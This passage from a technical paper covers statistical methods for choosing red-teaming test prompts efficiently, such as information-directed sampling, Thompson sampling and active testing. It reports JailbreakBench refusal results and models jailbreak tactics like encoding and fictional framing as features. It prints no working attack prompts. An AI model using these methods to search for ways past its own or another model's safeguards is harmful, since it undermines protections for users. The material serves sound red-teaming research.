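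"Greedy selection" therefore has a different meaning in this paper. It picks the prompt with the largest expected reduction, computed from the current mean estimates, whereas the Thompson version uses pass rates drawn from the posterior. The baseline is round-robin testing, which takes the prompts in turn. The table shows how much of the round-robin budget greedy selection saved in reaching round-robin testing's final accuracy. The earlier figure of 43–44% for the two agent benchmarks, GAIA and ALFWorld, comes from comparisons at other accuracy levels.

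| Benchmark | Prompts | A pass means | Main threshold | Saving at that threshold | Savings at other thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 27 | The agent answers a web-search question correctly | 0.90 | 40% | 40–67% |
| ALFWorld | 15 | The agent completes a simulated household task | 0.90 | 47% | 20–53% |
| MT-Bench | 80 | A judge prefers one chatbot's answer to another's | 0.75 | 48% | 30–74%, but none at 0.60 or 0.90 |
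| JailbreakBench | 100 | The model refuses a harmful request | 0.95 | 0% | 54–84% at 0.80 or below, but none at 0.90 |

The saving on JailbreakBench depends strongly on the threshold because a high threshold takes many runs to confirm. With the paper's prior, a tester needs about 38 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that the model's refusal rate on a prompt is above 0.95. About 95 of the 100 prompts appear to be above that threshold, so almost every prompt needs most of its equal share of 50 runs, which leaves little to redistribute. At a threshold of 0.80, about nine refusals in a row are enough, and at 0.50 about three. Greedy selection can then settle most prompts quickly and use the remaining runs on the few that the model refuses only some of the time. Adaptive selection therefore saves least when testers want to confirm that failures are rare, which is often their goal in red-teaming.

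The savings also depend on how accuracy is measured. The reference was the posterior given all stored runs, so the savings show how quickly a method reaches the answer that all the data would give. By this measure, after ten runs per prompt, round-robin testing had 3.4 times the error of greedy selection on GAIA and 3.0 times on ALFWorld. The ratios fell to 1.11 and 1.02 when the estimates were compared instead with a simple count of prompts whose observed pass rate was above the threshold. The paper notes that this count is itself noisy, since it relies on only 20 runs per prompt.

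At one budget on ALFWorld, the average errors were 0.13 for greedy selection, 0.25 for Thompson sampling and 0.38 for round-robin testing. Greedy selection probably does better than Thompson sampling because both methods already choose tests for their information, so Thompson sampling's random draws add little. The result isn't evidence against using Thompson sampling to find failures, since that task needs a source of exploration, which the random draws can provide.

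An adapted version of the method compares two systems, which could be two versions of the same model. It adds up the expected variance reductions for both systems and runs the chosen prompt on each. In a simulation with 50 prompts and 25 tests per system, this identified the better system in 84% of runs, compared with 74% for round-robin testing. Choosing prompts separately for each system raised this to 92%, but the two systems then almost never had the same set of tests.

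### Failure rates from adaptively chosen tests

A tester who looks for failures will see a higher failure rate than the pool's average. Suppose a pool holds 100 risky prompts that fail half the time and 900 others that fail 1% of the time. The pool's average failure rate is 5.9%, but if the tester picks a risky prompt nine times out of ten, about 45% of the tests will fail.

For a single prompt, by contrast, the recorded failure rate is usually too low. If a prompt fails half the time and a tester repeats it only when the first run fails, then half the time the tester records a rate of 0 and stops. Otherwise the two runs average 0.75 in expectation, so the expected recorded rate is 0.375 rather than the true 0.5. Further tests correct an early average that is too high, but when it is too low, the tester moves on and the low average remains. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*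 (2017) proves that many standard bandit rules produce this downward bias. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) derives the bias's approximate size for common rules and shows that it also distorts standard significance tests.

Choosing which prompt to report can reverse the bias. If 100 prompts each fail 10% of the time and the tester runs each ten times, there is a 72% chance that at least one will fail four times or more. Reporting only that prompt's observed failure rate would overstate its true rate at least fourfold. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the overall bias can be positive when the tester also uses the results to decide when to stop and which option to report.

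A Bayesian posterior does not need a correction for how the tester chose the prompts, because the choices depend only on results the posterior already includes. But the posterior still depends on the prior and the response model. To estimate the failure rate of the whole pool without relying on either, a tester can use *active testing*, which chooses tests adaptively and then reweights the results.

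Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived suitable weights. For a pool of N prompts and M tests, without repeats, let q_m be the probability with which the tester picked the prompt for test m. The weight for its result is

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1],

and the estimated failure rate is the average of weight times label. If the tester picks at random from the remaining prompts, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. A prompt that was more likely to be picked than this gets a smaller weight.

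With a single test, the weight is 1/(N q_1). In the example above, each risky prompt is drawn with probability 0.9/100 = 0.009 and has a weight of 0.11, while each of the others is drawn with probability 0.1/900 and has a weight of 9. The expected estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 9 = 0.059, which is the true average.

The correction works only if every untested prompt has some chance of being picked. If the rule never picks certain prompts, the estimate treats them as if they never fail. Greedy selection always picks one particular prompt, and IDS needs to spread its choice over at most two, so neither meets this condition. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random from the whole remaining pool in a small share of tests. Running fewer of these random tests makes the estimate less stable. With 100 tests from a pool of 1,000 and a random share of 10%, an early failure on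 a prompt that the rule would not otherwise pick gets a weight of about 9 and raises the estimated failure rate by 9 percentage points. With a random share of 1%, the same failure raises the estimate by 90 points.

Good weights can also make the estimate more precise than random testing does. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical rule for yes-or-no labels, which is to pick each prompt in proportion to the square root of its predicted failure probability. A prompt with a 64% predicted probability is then eight times as likely to be picked as one with 1%. Prompts that are likely to fail are therefore favoured both for estimating the overall rate and for finding failures, although a tester who only wants failures would concentrate on them much more.

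Trials on language models show moderate gains. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) estimated how well Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models performed on text-classification tasks. A second model, given a few labelled examples, predicted where the tested model would do badly. Across four of these tasks, the median error was 32% lower than with random testing. The second model could be much smaller than the tested one. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that its method needed 22.9% fewer expert labels on average for the same precision. Neither trial measured rare harmful responses, for which the predictions could be much less reliable.

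Active testing is also sensitive to wrong labels. Berrada and colleagues' method did poorly on one set of film reviews when both models were the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The researchers checked the 45 reviews on which the tested model did very badly and found that 75% had the wrong label. The method normally gains by concentrating on examples where it expects large errors, but here many of those errors were mistakes in the labels. It worked well again after they removed the 136 reviews with the largest errors. A red-teamer cannot safely do the same, because removing the results that look most wrong could also remove real failures.

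## How information-directed sampling chooses a prompt

Information-directed sampling combines expected regret and information gain into one number. For a single prompt x, the information ratio is

Δ(x)² / g(x),

where Δ(x) is the number of failures the tester expects to lose by testing x instead of the worst prompt, and g(x) is the information gain about which prompt is the worst. A low ratio means that the information costs few failures. IDS picks each test at random, using the probabilities that make the ratio as low as possible.

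### One round of the algorithm

1. Update the posterior with the latest label.
2. For each prompt x, compute the expected regret Δ(x), which is the expected failure probability of the worst prompt minus that of x.
3. For each prompt x, compute the information gain g(x) = I(A*; Y_x).
4. Find the probabilities π(x) that minimize [Σ π(x)Δ(x)]² / Σ π(x)g(x).
5. Draw one prompt with these probabilities, test it and return to step 1.

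In the example with three prompts and ten tests, the mean failure probabilities after five tests were 0.60 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.50 for C. The expected failure probability of the worst prompt is 0.708, which is higher than any of the means because whichever prompt turns out to be the worst will probably be above its current estimate. Each prompt's expected regret is 0.708 minus its mean.

For step 3, the tester works out how often a prompt would fail, assuming in turn that each prompt is the worst. C fails half the time overall, but 76% of the time if C is the worst, 34% if A is and 29% if B is. The more these figures differ, the more the tester learns from a label from C about which prompt is the worst.

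| Prompt | Expected regret | Information gain (bits) | Ratio | Chance under IDS | Chance under Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.108 | 0.028 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.458 | 0.024 | 8.64 | 0 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.208 | 0.129 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

Mixing A and C gives a ratio of 0.32, lower than that of either prompt alone. IDS tests the untried prompt C more often than Thompson sampling does, and it never tests B, which has higher expected regret than A or C and provides less information.

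### Why two prompts are enough

Each prompt is a point on a graph of expected regret against information gain. A mixture of prompts lies at the weighted average of their points, so all the mixtures fill a polygon whose corners are prompts. For a given information gain, the mixture with the least regret has the lowest ratio, so the best mixture is on an edge of the polygon. Each edge joins two corners, so the tester can form the best mixture from at most two prompts, as Russo and Van Roy proved.

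For two prompts with regrets Δ_1 < Δ_2 and gains g_1 < g_2, Kirschner (2021), in *Information-Directed Sampling*, gives the best probability for the second prompt as

p = Δ_1/(Δ_2 − Δ_1) − 2g_1/(g_2 − g_1),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. He also proves that the expected regret of the IDS mixture is never more than twice that of greedy selection on the same test.

The random draw is necessary. Suppose one prompt is known to fail half the time, and another fails either 75% or 25% of the time. If a deterministic rule that uses only the posterior ever picks the known prompt, the result adds no information, so the posterior stays the same and the rule picks that prompt forever. If the rule never picks the known prompt, it keeps testing the other one even when that prompt fails only 25% of the time. IDS avoids both problems by randomizing. For example, if the tester thinks there is a one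 in four chance that the second prompt fails 75% of the time, IDS tests each prompt with probability one half.

A large pool makes the search for the best pair slow, since a million prompts form about 500 billion pairs. Kirschner shows that a tester can fix the greedy choice as one member of the pair and search only for the other, which gives a ratio at most a third higher than the best one. Computing the information gains can still be slow. In Russo and Van Roy's tests with yes-or-no labels, each IDS decision took 0.01 seconds with 10 options and 0.19 seconds with 70, compared with about 0.00003 seconds for Thompson sampling. These times are negligible next to a query to a language model, but the computing time grows roughly with the square of the pool size. At that rate, one decision for a million prompts would take over a year, so large pools need approximations, such as estimates from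 posterior samples.

### A probe that finds almost nothing

In the three-prompt example, each test gave information only about the prompt being tested. IDS and Thompson sampling differ more when testing a poor prompt also gives information about better ones.

Suppose A and B are now two families of prompts, and the tester scores each response for severity between 0 and 1. Every response to either family scores 0 or 1. One family has a mean severity of 0.6 and the other 0.2, and the tester thinks A and B are equally likely to be the worse family. The tester can also use a probe, C, whose response scores exactly 0.1 if A is the worse family and 0 otherwise.

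The best choice always yields 0.6 on average. Testing A yields 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 on average, so the expected regret is 0.2 for A and likewise for B. The probe yields 0.05, for a regret of 0.55. But the probe reveals with certainty which family is better, which provides 1 bit of information, while testing either family provides 0.125 bits.

| Choice | Expected regret | Information gain (bits) | Ratio |
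|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.32 |
| C alone | 0.55 | 1 | 0.30 |
| C with probability 0.29, otherwise A | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

IDS uses the mixture in the last row. Thompson sampling never picks C, because C cannot be the best choice. An upper-confidence-bound rule that uses the known scores doesn't pick C either, because C's highest possible score of 0.1 is below the lowest possible mean of A or B.

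The mixture changes with the results. If IDS draws A first and the model fails, the odds that A is the worse family rise to three to one. The expected regret of testing A again falls to 0.1, and its ratio falls to 0.11. Adding any chance of testing C would now raise the ratio, so IDS tests A again.

### The regret bound

Suppose the information ratio never exceeds λ. On test t, the expected regret Δ_t and the information gain g_t then satisfy Δ_t² ≤ λg_t, or Δ_t ≤ √(λg_t). Adding this up over T tests gives

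Δ_1 + … + Δ_T ≤ √λ (√g_1 + … + √g_T) ≤ √(λT(g_1 + … + g_T)).

The second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the sum of T square roots is at most the square root of T times the sum of the numbers under them. The gains also have a fixed budget. Each g_t is the expected fall in the entropy of A*, which starts at H(A*) and cannot go below zero, so the gains add up to at most H(A*) on average. Therefore

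expected regret ≤ √(λ × H(A*) × T).

Because the bound grows with √T, the average loss per test shrinks towards zero as the budget grows.

The derivation holds for any rule whose ratio stays below λ. IDS has the lowest possible ratio at each step, so Russo and Van Roy can reuse limits they had already proved for the ratio of Thompson sampling. Their bounds for the standard problem types are therefore the same for both rules, and the evidence that IDS does better comes from examples and simulations.

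The bound can be far above the actual regret. In the probe example, the ratio is highest at the start, at 0.24, when the entropy is 1 bit. For 100 tests the bound is √(0.24 × 1 × 100) = 4.9, but a tester who runs C first and then tests the worse family has a total expected regret of 0.55. For a pool of K prompts with no assumed relation, Russo and Van Roy prove that the ratio is at most K/2, with information measured in natural logarithms. With 1,000 such prompts, the bound guarantees nothing for fewer than about 3,450 tests, because it is larger than the number of tests. Tighter bounds need a response model that relates the prompts.

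The guarantee is also an average over the tester's prior, and it assumes that the prior is correct. Expected regret can be low even if the rule does badly in a situation the tester considers unlikely. For example, a situation with a 1% chance in which the rule misses 500 failures adds only 5 to the expected regret.

A wrong prior can do more damage. Suppose developers have blocked the probe, so C always scores 0, but the tester still believes that a score of 0 proves B is the worse family. After one test of C, the tester is certain that B is worse. If A is actually worse, each later test finds an average of 0.2 failures instead of 0.6, so 100 further tests find 40 fewer failures on average. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so no later result corrects the mistake. A tester who had allowed even a small chance that the probe was misleading could recover. Kirschner listed the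 effect of wrong priors on Bayesian IDS as an open problem in 2021.

### Changing the exponent

Squaring the regret is one choice of exponent, and others give different mixtures. In the probe example, a rule that divided plain regret by information would always test C, because C has the lowest regret per bit. The probability of testing C is 0.29 with the square, 0.07 with the cube, and below 0.001 with the fourth power. A higher exponent penalizes large losses more heavily, so the rule takes smaller risks and learns more slowly.

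The exponent also determines how the bound grows. If cubed regret divided by information never exceeds λ, the same kind of argument gives an expected regret of at most (λ × H(A*))^(1/3) × T^(2/3). This is a weaker guarantee, since for 1,000 tests T^(2/3) is 100 and √T is about 32. It is useful when every informative test has high regret. Suppose the tester's best guess loses δ failures per test, and the only informative test loses about 1 and gives δ² bits. Information of this size is typical, because distinguishing two failure probabilities that differ by δ takes on the order of 1/δ² tests. As the guess improves and δ shrinks, the lowest squared ratio grows like 4/δ, so no fixed λ limits it, while the lowest cubed ratio stays at about 6.75.

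A tester can use ordinary IDS, with the square, without knowing in advance which kind of problem it is. Lattimore and György (2020) proved in *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio* that in problems with the weaker guarantee, the T^(2/3) bound for ordinary IDS is at most 1.44 times as large as the bound for the version with the cube.

Russo and Van Roy offer a variant of IDS with a more direct way to adjust exploration. It minimizes squared regret minus λ times the information gain, and the tester sets λ. In the probe example, λ = 0.24 reproduces the IDS mixture, and λ = 0.30 raises the probability of C to 0.50. The regret bound still holds with the chosen λ, as long as λ is never smaller than the IDS ratio.

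### Comparisons with other rules

In some of Russo and Van Roy's examples, IDS does much better than Thompson sampling. In one, exactly one of d features matters, and the learner can test any combination of them. In red-teaming terms, suppose that exactly one of 1,024 tactics works against the model and that a prompt can combine several. A prompt with n tactics scores 1/n if it includes the working one and 0 otherwise. The best prompt uses the working tactic alone, so Thompson sampling only tests single tactics and needs about 512 tests on average. IDS puts half of the remaining tactics into each prompt and finds the right one in ten tests. Combining tactics doesn't lower the expected score on the first test, because every combination has the same expected score of 1/1,024. The ratio for IDS is about 1.0 per bit, compared with 89 for Thompson sampling.

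This result depends on exact scores. The first test has to distinguish a score of 1/512 from 0, which no judge of language-model responses could do reliably. Real tactics may also interfere with each other when combined.

IDS can also pursue information that only becomes useful after several tests. The knowledge-gradient rule values a test by how much its result would improve the next greedy choice. In the earlier example, one prompt is known to fail half the time, and the uncertain prompt has a one in four chance of failing more often than that. A single failure of the uncertain prompt would raise its estimated failure probability only to 0.5, which matches the known prompt, so no single result can improve the greedy choice. The knowledge-gradient rule therefore keeps testing the known prompt and never reveals whether the other fails more often. IDS values any fall in entropy and tests the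 uncertain prompt half the time.

Russo and Van Roy also simulated three standard problems. The first two had ten unrelated options and 1,000 tests, with yes-or-no labels in one and continuous scores with Gaussian noise in the other. The third had 30 options described by five features, with a linear relation between features and scores. In the second and third problems, IDS used a variance-based approximation of information gain. The table gives the average regret:

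| Rule | Yes-or-no labels | Gaussian scores | Linear scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 18.0 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Upper confidence bound, standard margin | 130.7 | 157.6 | 58.7 |
| Upper confidence bound, reduced margin | 36.3 | 53.8 | 29.1 |
| Upper confidence bound from the posterior (Bayes UCB) | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 65.5 | 33.2 |
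| Knowledge gradient, allowing for repeated tests | 18.4 | 50.3 | 30.0 |

IDS had lower average regret than Thompson sampling in all three problems. The reduced-margin rule beat IDS with Gaussian scores and matched it with linear scores. But for those two problems, the researchers chose the rule's margin by trying many values on the same kind of problem and keeping the best, which a red-teamer who runs one campaign cannot do.

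For yes-or-no labels, the best of ten options would produce about 909 failures in 1,000 tests on average. IDS would find about 891 and Thompson sampling about 881. IDS therefore cuts regret by a third compared with Thompson sampling, but finds only about 1% more failures. The advantage would probably matter more with a small budget or rare failures, but these simulations tested neither.

IDS was also less consistent than Thompson sampling when scores were Gaussian. Its median regret was 39, compared with 62 for Thompson sampling, but in the worst 5% of runs its regret was at least 158, compared with 127 for Thompson sampling. A tester with only one campaign might accept a slightly higher average regret to avoid such bad runs.

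### Looking only one test ahead

IDS compares the regret and the information from the next test without accounting for how many tests remain. In the probe example, it tests C first with probability 0.29 whether the budget is one test or a thousand. With one test left, the information is useless and choosing C loses an extra 0.35. Over four tests, greedy selection has an expected regret of 0.53, slightly less than the 0.55 from testing C first. With five or more, testing C first is better. The efficient nonmyopic search of Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, includes the number of remaining tests in every score.

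Russo and Van Roy compared IDS with the knowledge-gradient rule, which, unlike IDS, uses the budget. With Gaussian scores, the knowledge-gradient rule had slightly lower regret for short budgets (9.2 against 9.8 for IDS over 10 tests, and 25.4 against 27.3 over 100). IDS had lower regret for long ones (68.4 against 80.0 over 2,000 tests). Ignoring the budget therefore raised IDS's regret by about 7% in the short runs. They expect a modified version of IDS could use a known budget better, but they did not develop one.

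Because IDS looks only one test ahead, it can also miss the value of a combination of tests. Suppose two probes each give a yes or a no, both equally likely, and A is the worse family if the answers match. Either answer alone gives no information about which family is worse, but the two together identify it. IDS assigns the first probe zero information gain, so it never runs it. The loss is small if direct tests quickly show which family is worse. But if the families' failure probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, greedy testing finds about seven fewer failures over 1,000 tests than always testing the worse family would, while running the two probes first would find about one fewer.

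### Frequentist versions

A frequentist version of IDS replaces the posterior with a confidence set, the range of parameter values that fit the results so far, so it does not need a prior. The estimated regret of a prompt is the highest plausible failure probability in the pool minus the current estimate for that prompt. The information gain measures how well a test would separate the current estimate from alternative parameter values under which a different prompt would have the highest failure probability. The rule then minimizes the same ratio of squared regret to information gain.

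*Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues, 2020) proves regret bounds for a version of this kind. The bounds hold for each possible set of true parameters, rather than on average over a prior, but still assume a linear response model. Regret grows at most slightly faster than √T, and as T becomes very large it matches the lowest rate that any consistently good rule can achieve.

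One of their test problems shows why a clearly poor choice can be worth testing even late in the search. Prompts 1, 2 and 3 have mean scores of u, 0.99u + 0.02v and v, respectively. The true values are u = 1 and v = 0, so prompt 1 is best and prompt 2 is only 0.01 behind. Prompt 2 would be better than prompt 1 if v were above 0.5, so the tester has to learn v. Testing prompt 3 measures v directly but scores 1 less than testing prompt 1. Testing prompt 2 loses only 0.01, but v affects its score so little that the tester needs 2,500 tests to learn as much about v, for a total loss of 25. Thompson sampling and upper-confidence-bound rules soon stop testing prompt 3, but IDS continues to test it.

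In simulations, Kirschner and colleagues found that IDS performed about as well as an upper-confidence-bound rule early on and could do much better over very long runs. Kirschner cautions that this advantage may appear too late to matter in many applications, because it takes more tests to appear when the best two options are closer together. He also notes that frequentist IDS often does no better than Bayesian rules, including Thompson sampling, because its confidence sets tend to be too wide. A red-teamer who doubts the prior can use frequentist IDS as a safeguard, but may find fewer failures if the prior was reasonable.

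### Paying for a human's answer

A red-teamer may have to decide when to pay an expert to check what counts as harmful. The expert's answer can show which earlier responses are harmful, though it doesn't produce a new failure. Jeon and Van Roy (2024) studied a simplified problem with the same structure in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*.

An agent has N actions. Each action produces outcome 1 with an unknown probability φ, and outcome 0 otherwise. A human's preference for outcome 1 from that action is θ, an unknown number between 0 and 1. The action's average reward is φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ), which is high when the likely outcome is the one the human prefers. The agent sees the outcome but never the reward. To learn about θ, it can ask the human about one action at a time, with a penalty of 1 for each question, and the human answers yes with probability θ.

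Thompson sampling never asks the human a question, because a question can never be the best choice: its reward is −1, while every ordinary action has a reward of at least 0. Without answers, the agent cannot tell which outcomes the human prefers, and all N actions remain equally likely to be the best. Thompson sampling keeps choosing among them at random, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of steps.

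IDS selects questions because they provide information. Jeon and Van Roy used the variant that measures information about all the unknown parameters, and proved that its regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from a logarithmic factor. IDS therefore beats Thompson sampling in the long run, but the proof guarantees little for realistic numbers of steps. With 16 actions and 16 possible questions, the bound drops below the largest possible regret only after about a billion steps.

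Their simulation is more encouraging, although it did not include Thompson sampling. Over ten random problems with 16 actions, the regret of IDS grew roughly with √T. The simulation compared IDS with agents that explored for 3,200 or 16,000 steps, divided evenly among actions and questions, and then always took the action that looked best. Even after trying each action and question 500 times, these agents often settled on the wrong action, and their regret kept growing in proportion to the number of steps.

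## What linear and low-rank response models assume and deliver

If no relation between prompts is assumed, the bound on the information ratio grows with the size of the pool. With a response model, the bound can depend instead on a much smaller number, such as the number of features that describe a prompt. *Adaptive Sampling for Discovery* proves such bounds for IDS, with each prompt counted once, under generalized linear models and low-rank tables.

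### Generalized linear models

The tester describes each prompt by d numbers called features. A feature can record whether the prompt uses a certain trick, or it can be one coordinate of an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. The model multiplies each feature by an unknown weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a failure probability with a fixed increasing function μ, called the link:

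failure probability of x = μ(θ_1 x_1 + … + θ_d x_d).

In a linear model, μ leaves the sum unchanged. In a logistic model, μ(z) = e^z/(1 + e^z), which lies between 0 and 1. The table shows a logistic model with three features: a constant with weight −3, encoding with weight 2 and fictional framing with weight 1.

| Prompt | Encoded | Fictional | Weighted sum | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
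| Plain request | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Encoded request | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Fictional request | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Encoded and fictional request | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

A tester who knows the first three failure probabilities can calculate the fourth without a test. The result depends on the link function, since a linear model fitted to the same three prompts would predict 0.34. Neither model accounts for interference between the two tricks unless the tester adds a feature for the combination.

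### Low-rank tables

A low-rank model arranges the failure probabilities in a table, for example with topics as rows and phrasings as columns. In the simplest case, rank one, each cell is a row factor times a column factor. Here the row factors are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the column factors are 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

| Topic | Direct | Fictional | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
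| Privacy | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Weapons | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In a rank-one table, the first row and first column determine every other cell. For example, the cell for encoded privacy requests is 0.80 × 0.05/0.08 = 0.50. A table of rank r is the sum of r rank-one tables. A rank-3 table with 100 rows and 100 columns has 10,000 cells but only 591 free parameters. The rows could also be prompts and the columns different language models.

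Linear and low-rank response models both need their unknown weights or factors to stay fixed during the search. Russo and Van Roy assume that, given those values, the results at each step are independent draws from the same distribution. Retraining the tested model can change those values, a different embedding changes the features, and a new judge changes what the labels measure.

### The linear bound with 10,000 prompts

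For a linear model whose labels lie between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy prove that the information ratio of IDS is at most d/2, with information measured in nats. The proof uses a table with a row and a column for every prompt. Each entry is the change in the expected label of the row's prompt if the tester learned that the column's prompt was the worst, weighted by the chances that each is the worst. The expected regret of Thompson sampling is the sum of the diagonal, and its information gain is at least twice the sum of the squared entries. With d features, the table has rank at most d, so the square of the diagonal sum is at most d times the sum of the squared entries. The ratio for Thompson sampling is therefore at most d/2, and the ratio for IDS cannot be higher.

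Suppose the pool has n = 10,000 prompts with 768 embedding features each. If repeats earn credit, the tester only needs to identify one best prompt, whose identity has entropy of at most ln n = 9.21 nats. The regret bound is √(d/2 × ln n × T), which guarantees nothing until it falls below T, after about 3,500 tests.

If each prompt counts only once, the tester has to learn about a whole ranking, which can have much more entropy than the identity of the best prompt. A counting argument limits this entropy. For any two prompts, the weights that give them equal sums form a flat surface in weight space, and crossing that surface swaps their order. There are fewer than n²/2 such surfaces, which divide the space into at most n^(2d) regions. All the weights in a region give the same ranking, so the entropy of the ranking is at most 2d ln n. The regret bound becomes d√(T ln n).

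| Features | Tests before the bound falls below T, if repeats earn credit | Tests before the bound falls below T, if each prompt counts once |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | about 3,500 | about 5.4 million |
| 10 | about 46 | about 900 |

With 768 features and no credit for repeats, the bound therefore stays above T for the whole pool. IDS may still perform well, because the bound can be far above the actual regret, as in the probe example. At 10,000 tests the bound is about 233,000 missed failures, but the true regret is zero because the tester has run every prompt in the pool.

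A bound below T is also a low standard, because no rule can lose more than 0.3T if the model fails on the worst prompt only 30% of the time. With 768 features and credit for repeats, the bound drops below 0.3T only after about 39,000 tests.

The counting argument replaces a faulty step in *Adaptive Sampling for Discovery*. The paper bounds the entropy of the ranking by the entropy of the weights, which it puts at about d log d for Gaussian weights. But continuous quantities like these weights have a different kind of entropy, which depends on the units and can be zero or negative, so it can't serve as the bound. For example, a weight equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 has a continuous entropy of zero. But if prompt A is the worst when the weight is above one half and prompt B is the worst otherwise, the tester has one bit of uncertainty about which is worst.

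In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, Dong and Van Roy (2018) group parameter values whose best choices are nearly as good as each other, and count only the information needed to identify the group. For linear models with credit for repeats, this gives Thompson sampling a bound that does not depend on the size of the pool.

For some priors, no rule can improve on the bound with d/2 by more than a constant factor.

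### Yes-or-no labels

Theorem 1 of *Adaptive Sampling for Discovery* extends the linear result to other link functions. If the link function's slope never exceeds L, the information ratio is at most Ld/2 and the expected regret is at most on the order of √(dLHT), where H is the entropy of the ordered list of the T worst prompts. The paper presents logistic regression as an example, but the proof does not cover logistic models with yes-or-no labels.

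Following Dong and Van Roy, the proof inverts the link to turn each label back into a noisy linear score. This works only if the noise has the same distribution for every prompt. But the noise in a yes-or-no label depends on the failure probability p. Its variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. Dong and Van Roy therefore only conjectured the d/2 bound for logistic models. The ratio stayed below d/2 in all their simulations, which used up to 20 features and both gentle and steep links.

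Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits*, proved a higher limit of 4.5d/α² for Thompson sampling, which also holds for the variant of IDS based on information about all the weights. They scale the features and weights to length at most 1 and multiply the weighted sum by a slope β. The number α describes how well the pool matches the possible weights. The tester calculates it by finding the highest weighted sum that any prompt reaches under each possible set of weights, then taking the lowest of these values. Since α is at most 1, the limit is at least nine times d/2.

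Setting β = 5 allows failure probabilities from below 1% to above 99%. In the most favourable case, α = 1, the regret bound then falls below T after about 4,250 tests with 10 features and about 38 million with 768, even when repeats earn credit. For α to be positive, at least one prompt in the pool must fail more than half the time under every set of weights the tester considers possible, so the result gives no guarantee if all failures might be rare.

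Other results for logistic models leave the same gap. *Lifting the Information Ratio* (2022) proves a bound for Thompson sampling that does not depend on the slope, but it grows with √(KdT) for K options, d features and T tests. Even with 10 features, a pool of 10,000 prompts would need on the order of 100,000 tests for this bound to be useful. *On the Performance of Thompson Sampling on Logistic Bandits* (Dong, Ma and Van Roy, 2019) proves that no rule performs well on some logistic problems. In these problems, the best prompt for one set of weights does badly under many others. Gouverneur and colleagues found an error in that paper's upper bound, so only the negative result is safe to use.

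### When the low-rank bound is useful

Theorem 2 of *Adaptive Sampling for Discovery* covers an m-by-m table M of rank r. It limits the ratio of cubed regret to information to 4B(B² + 1)r³γ², where B is a limit on the size of the entries. Apart from a constant, the expected regret is then at most

[4B(B² + 1) r³ γ² H(M) T²]^(1/3),

where H(M) is the entropy of the table.

The number γ comes from a condition called incoherence, which requires the pattern of failures to be spread over many rows and columns. No row or column may have more than γ times an equal share of the total of the squared factors. In the example table, the squared row factors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, so fraud has 69% of the total, or 2.1 times an equal share of one third. Among the columns, encoded requests have 79%, or 2.4 times an equal share, so γ must be at least 2.4. For higher ranks, the same calculation uses r perpendicular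 directions of length 1 for the rows and r for the columns.

Low rank without incoherence can be useless to a tester. If the model fails in just one cell of a 100-by-100 table, the table has rank one, but the whole pattern lies in a single row and a single column, so γ = 100. The tester can find that cell only by testing it or by eliminating the other 9,999. Many of the weaknesses red-teamers look for could be this narrow.

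Even with good incoherence, the bound is useful only for certain budgets. The paper estimates H(M) at about mr log(mr) for Gaussian factors. This is again a continuous entropy, but counting the possible rankings gives a figure that grows at a similar rate. The bound then grows more slowly than T when T is well above mr⁴ and well below m², the number of cells. For m = 100 and r = 3, these limits are 8,100 and 10,000, so the tester would have to run at least 81% of the table before the guarantee could apply.

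That calculation leaves out the logarithm. Including it raises the lower limit for rank 3 to about 46,000 tests, which is more than the number of cells in the table. The lower limit is about 8,500 tests for rank 2 and about 460 for rank 1. Even with all the other constants set to 1, a rank-3 table would need more than about 600 rows and 600 columns for any number of tests to satisfy both limits.

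### Sparse linear models

In a sparse linear model, only s of the d features have non-zero weights, and the tester does not know which. The earlier search for one working tactic among 1,024 is an extreme case, with s = 1.

Hao, Lattimore and Deng (2021), in *Information Directed Sampling for Sparse Linear Bandits*, proved that upper-confidence-bound rules can fail in sparse linear models when there are many more features than tests. In their example, some options use many features at once, so their results quickly show which features matter, but these options also share a feature that makes them score poorly. The other options use only a few features and score better, but reveal less. An upper-confidence-bound rule drops the informative options once it has enough results to show that they score poorly, which can be before the results show which features matter. Its average loss per test then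 hardly falls. IDS can keep testing the informative options for what they reveal about the others.

For IDS, Hao and colleagues proved that expected regret is at most the smaller of the ordinary linear bound and

[s² Δ T²/(2C)]^(1/3),

where Δ is at most ln n. The number C measures how well the tester can vary the features independently by mixing prompts. If features lie between −1 and 1, C is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when the features are uncorrelated and always equal to −1 or 1.

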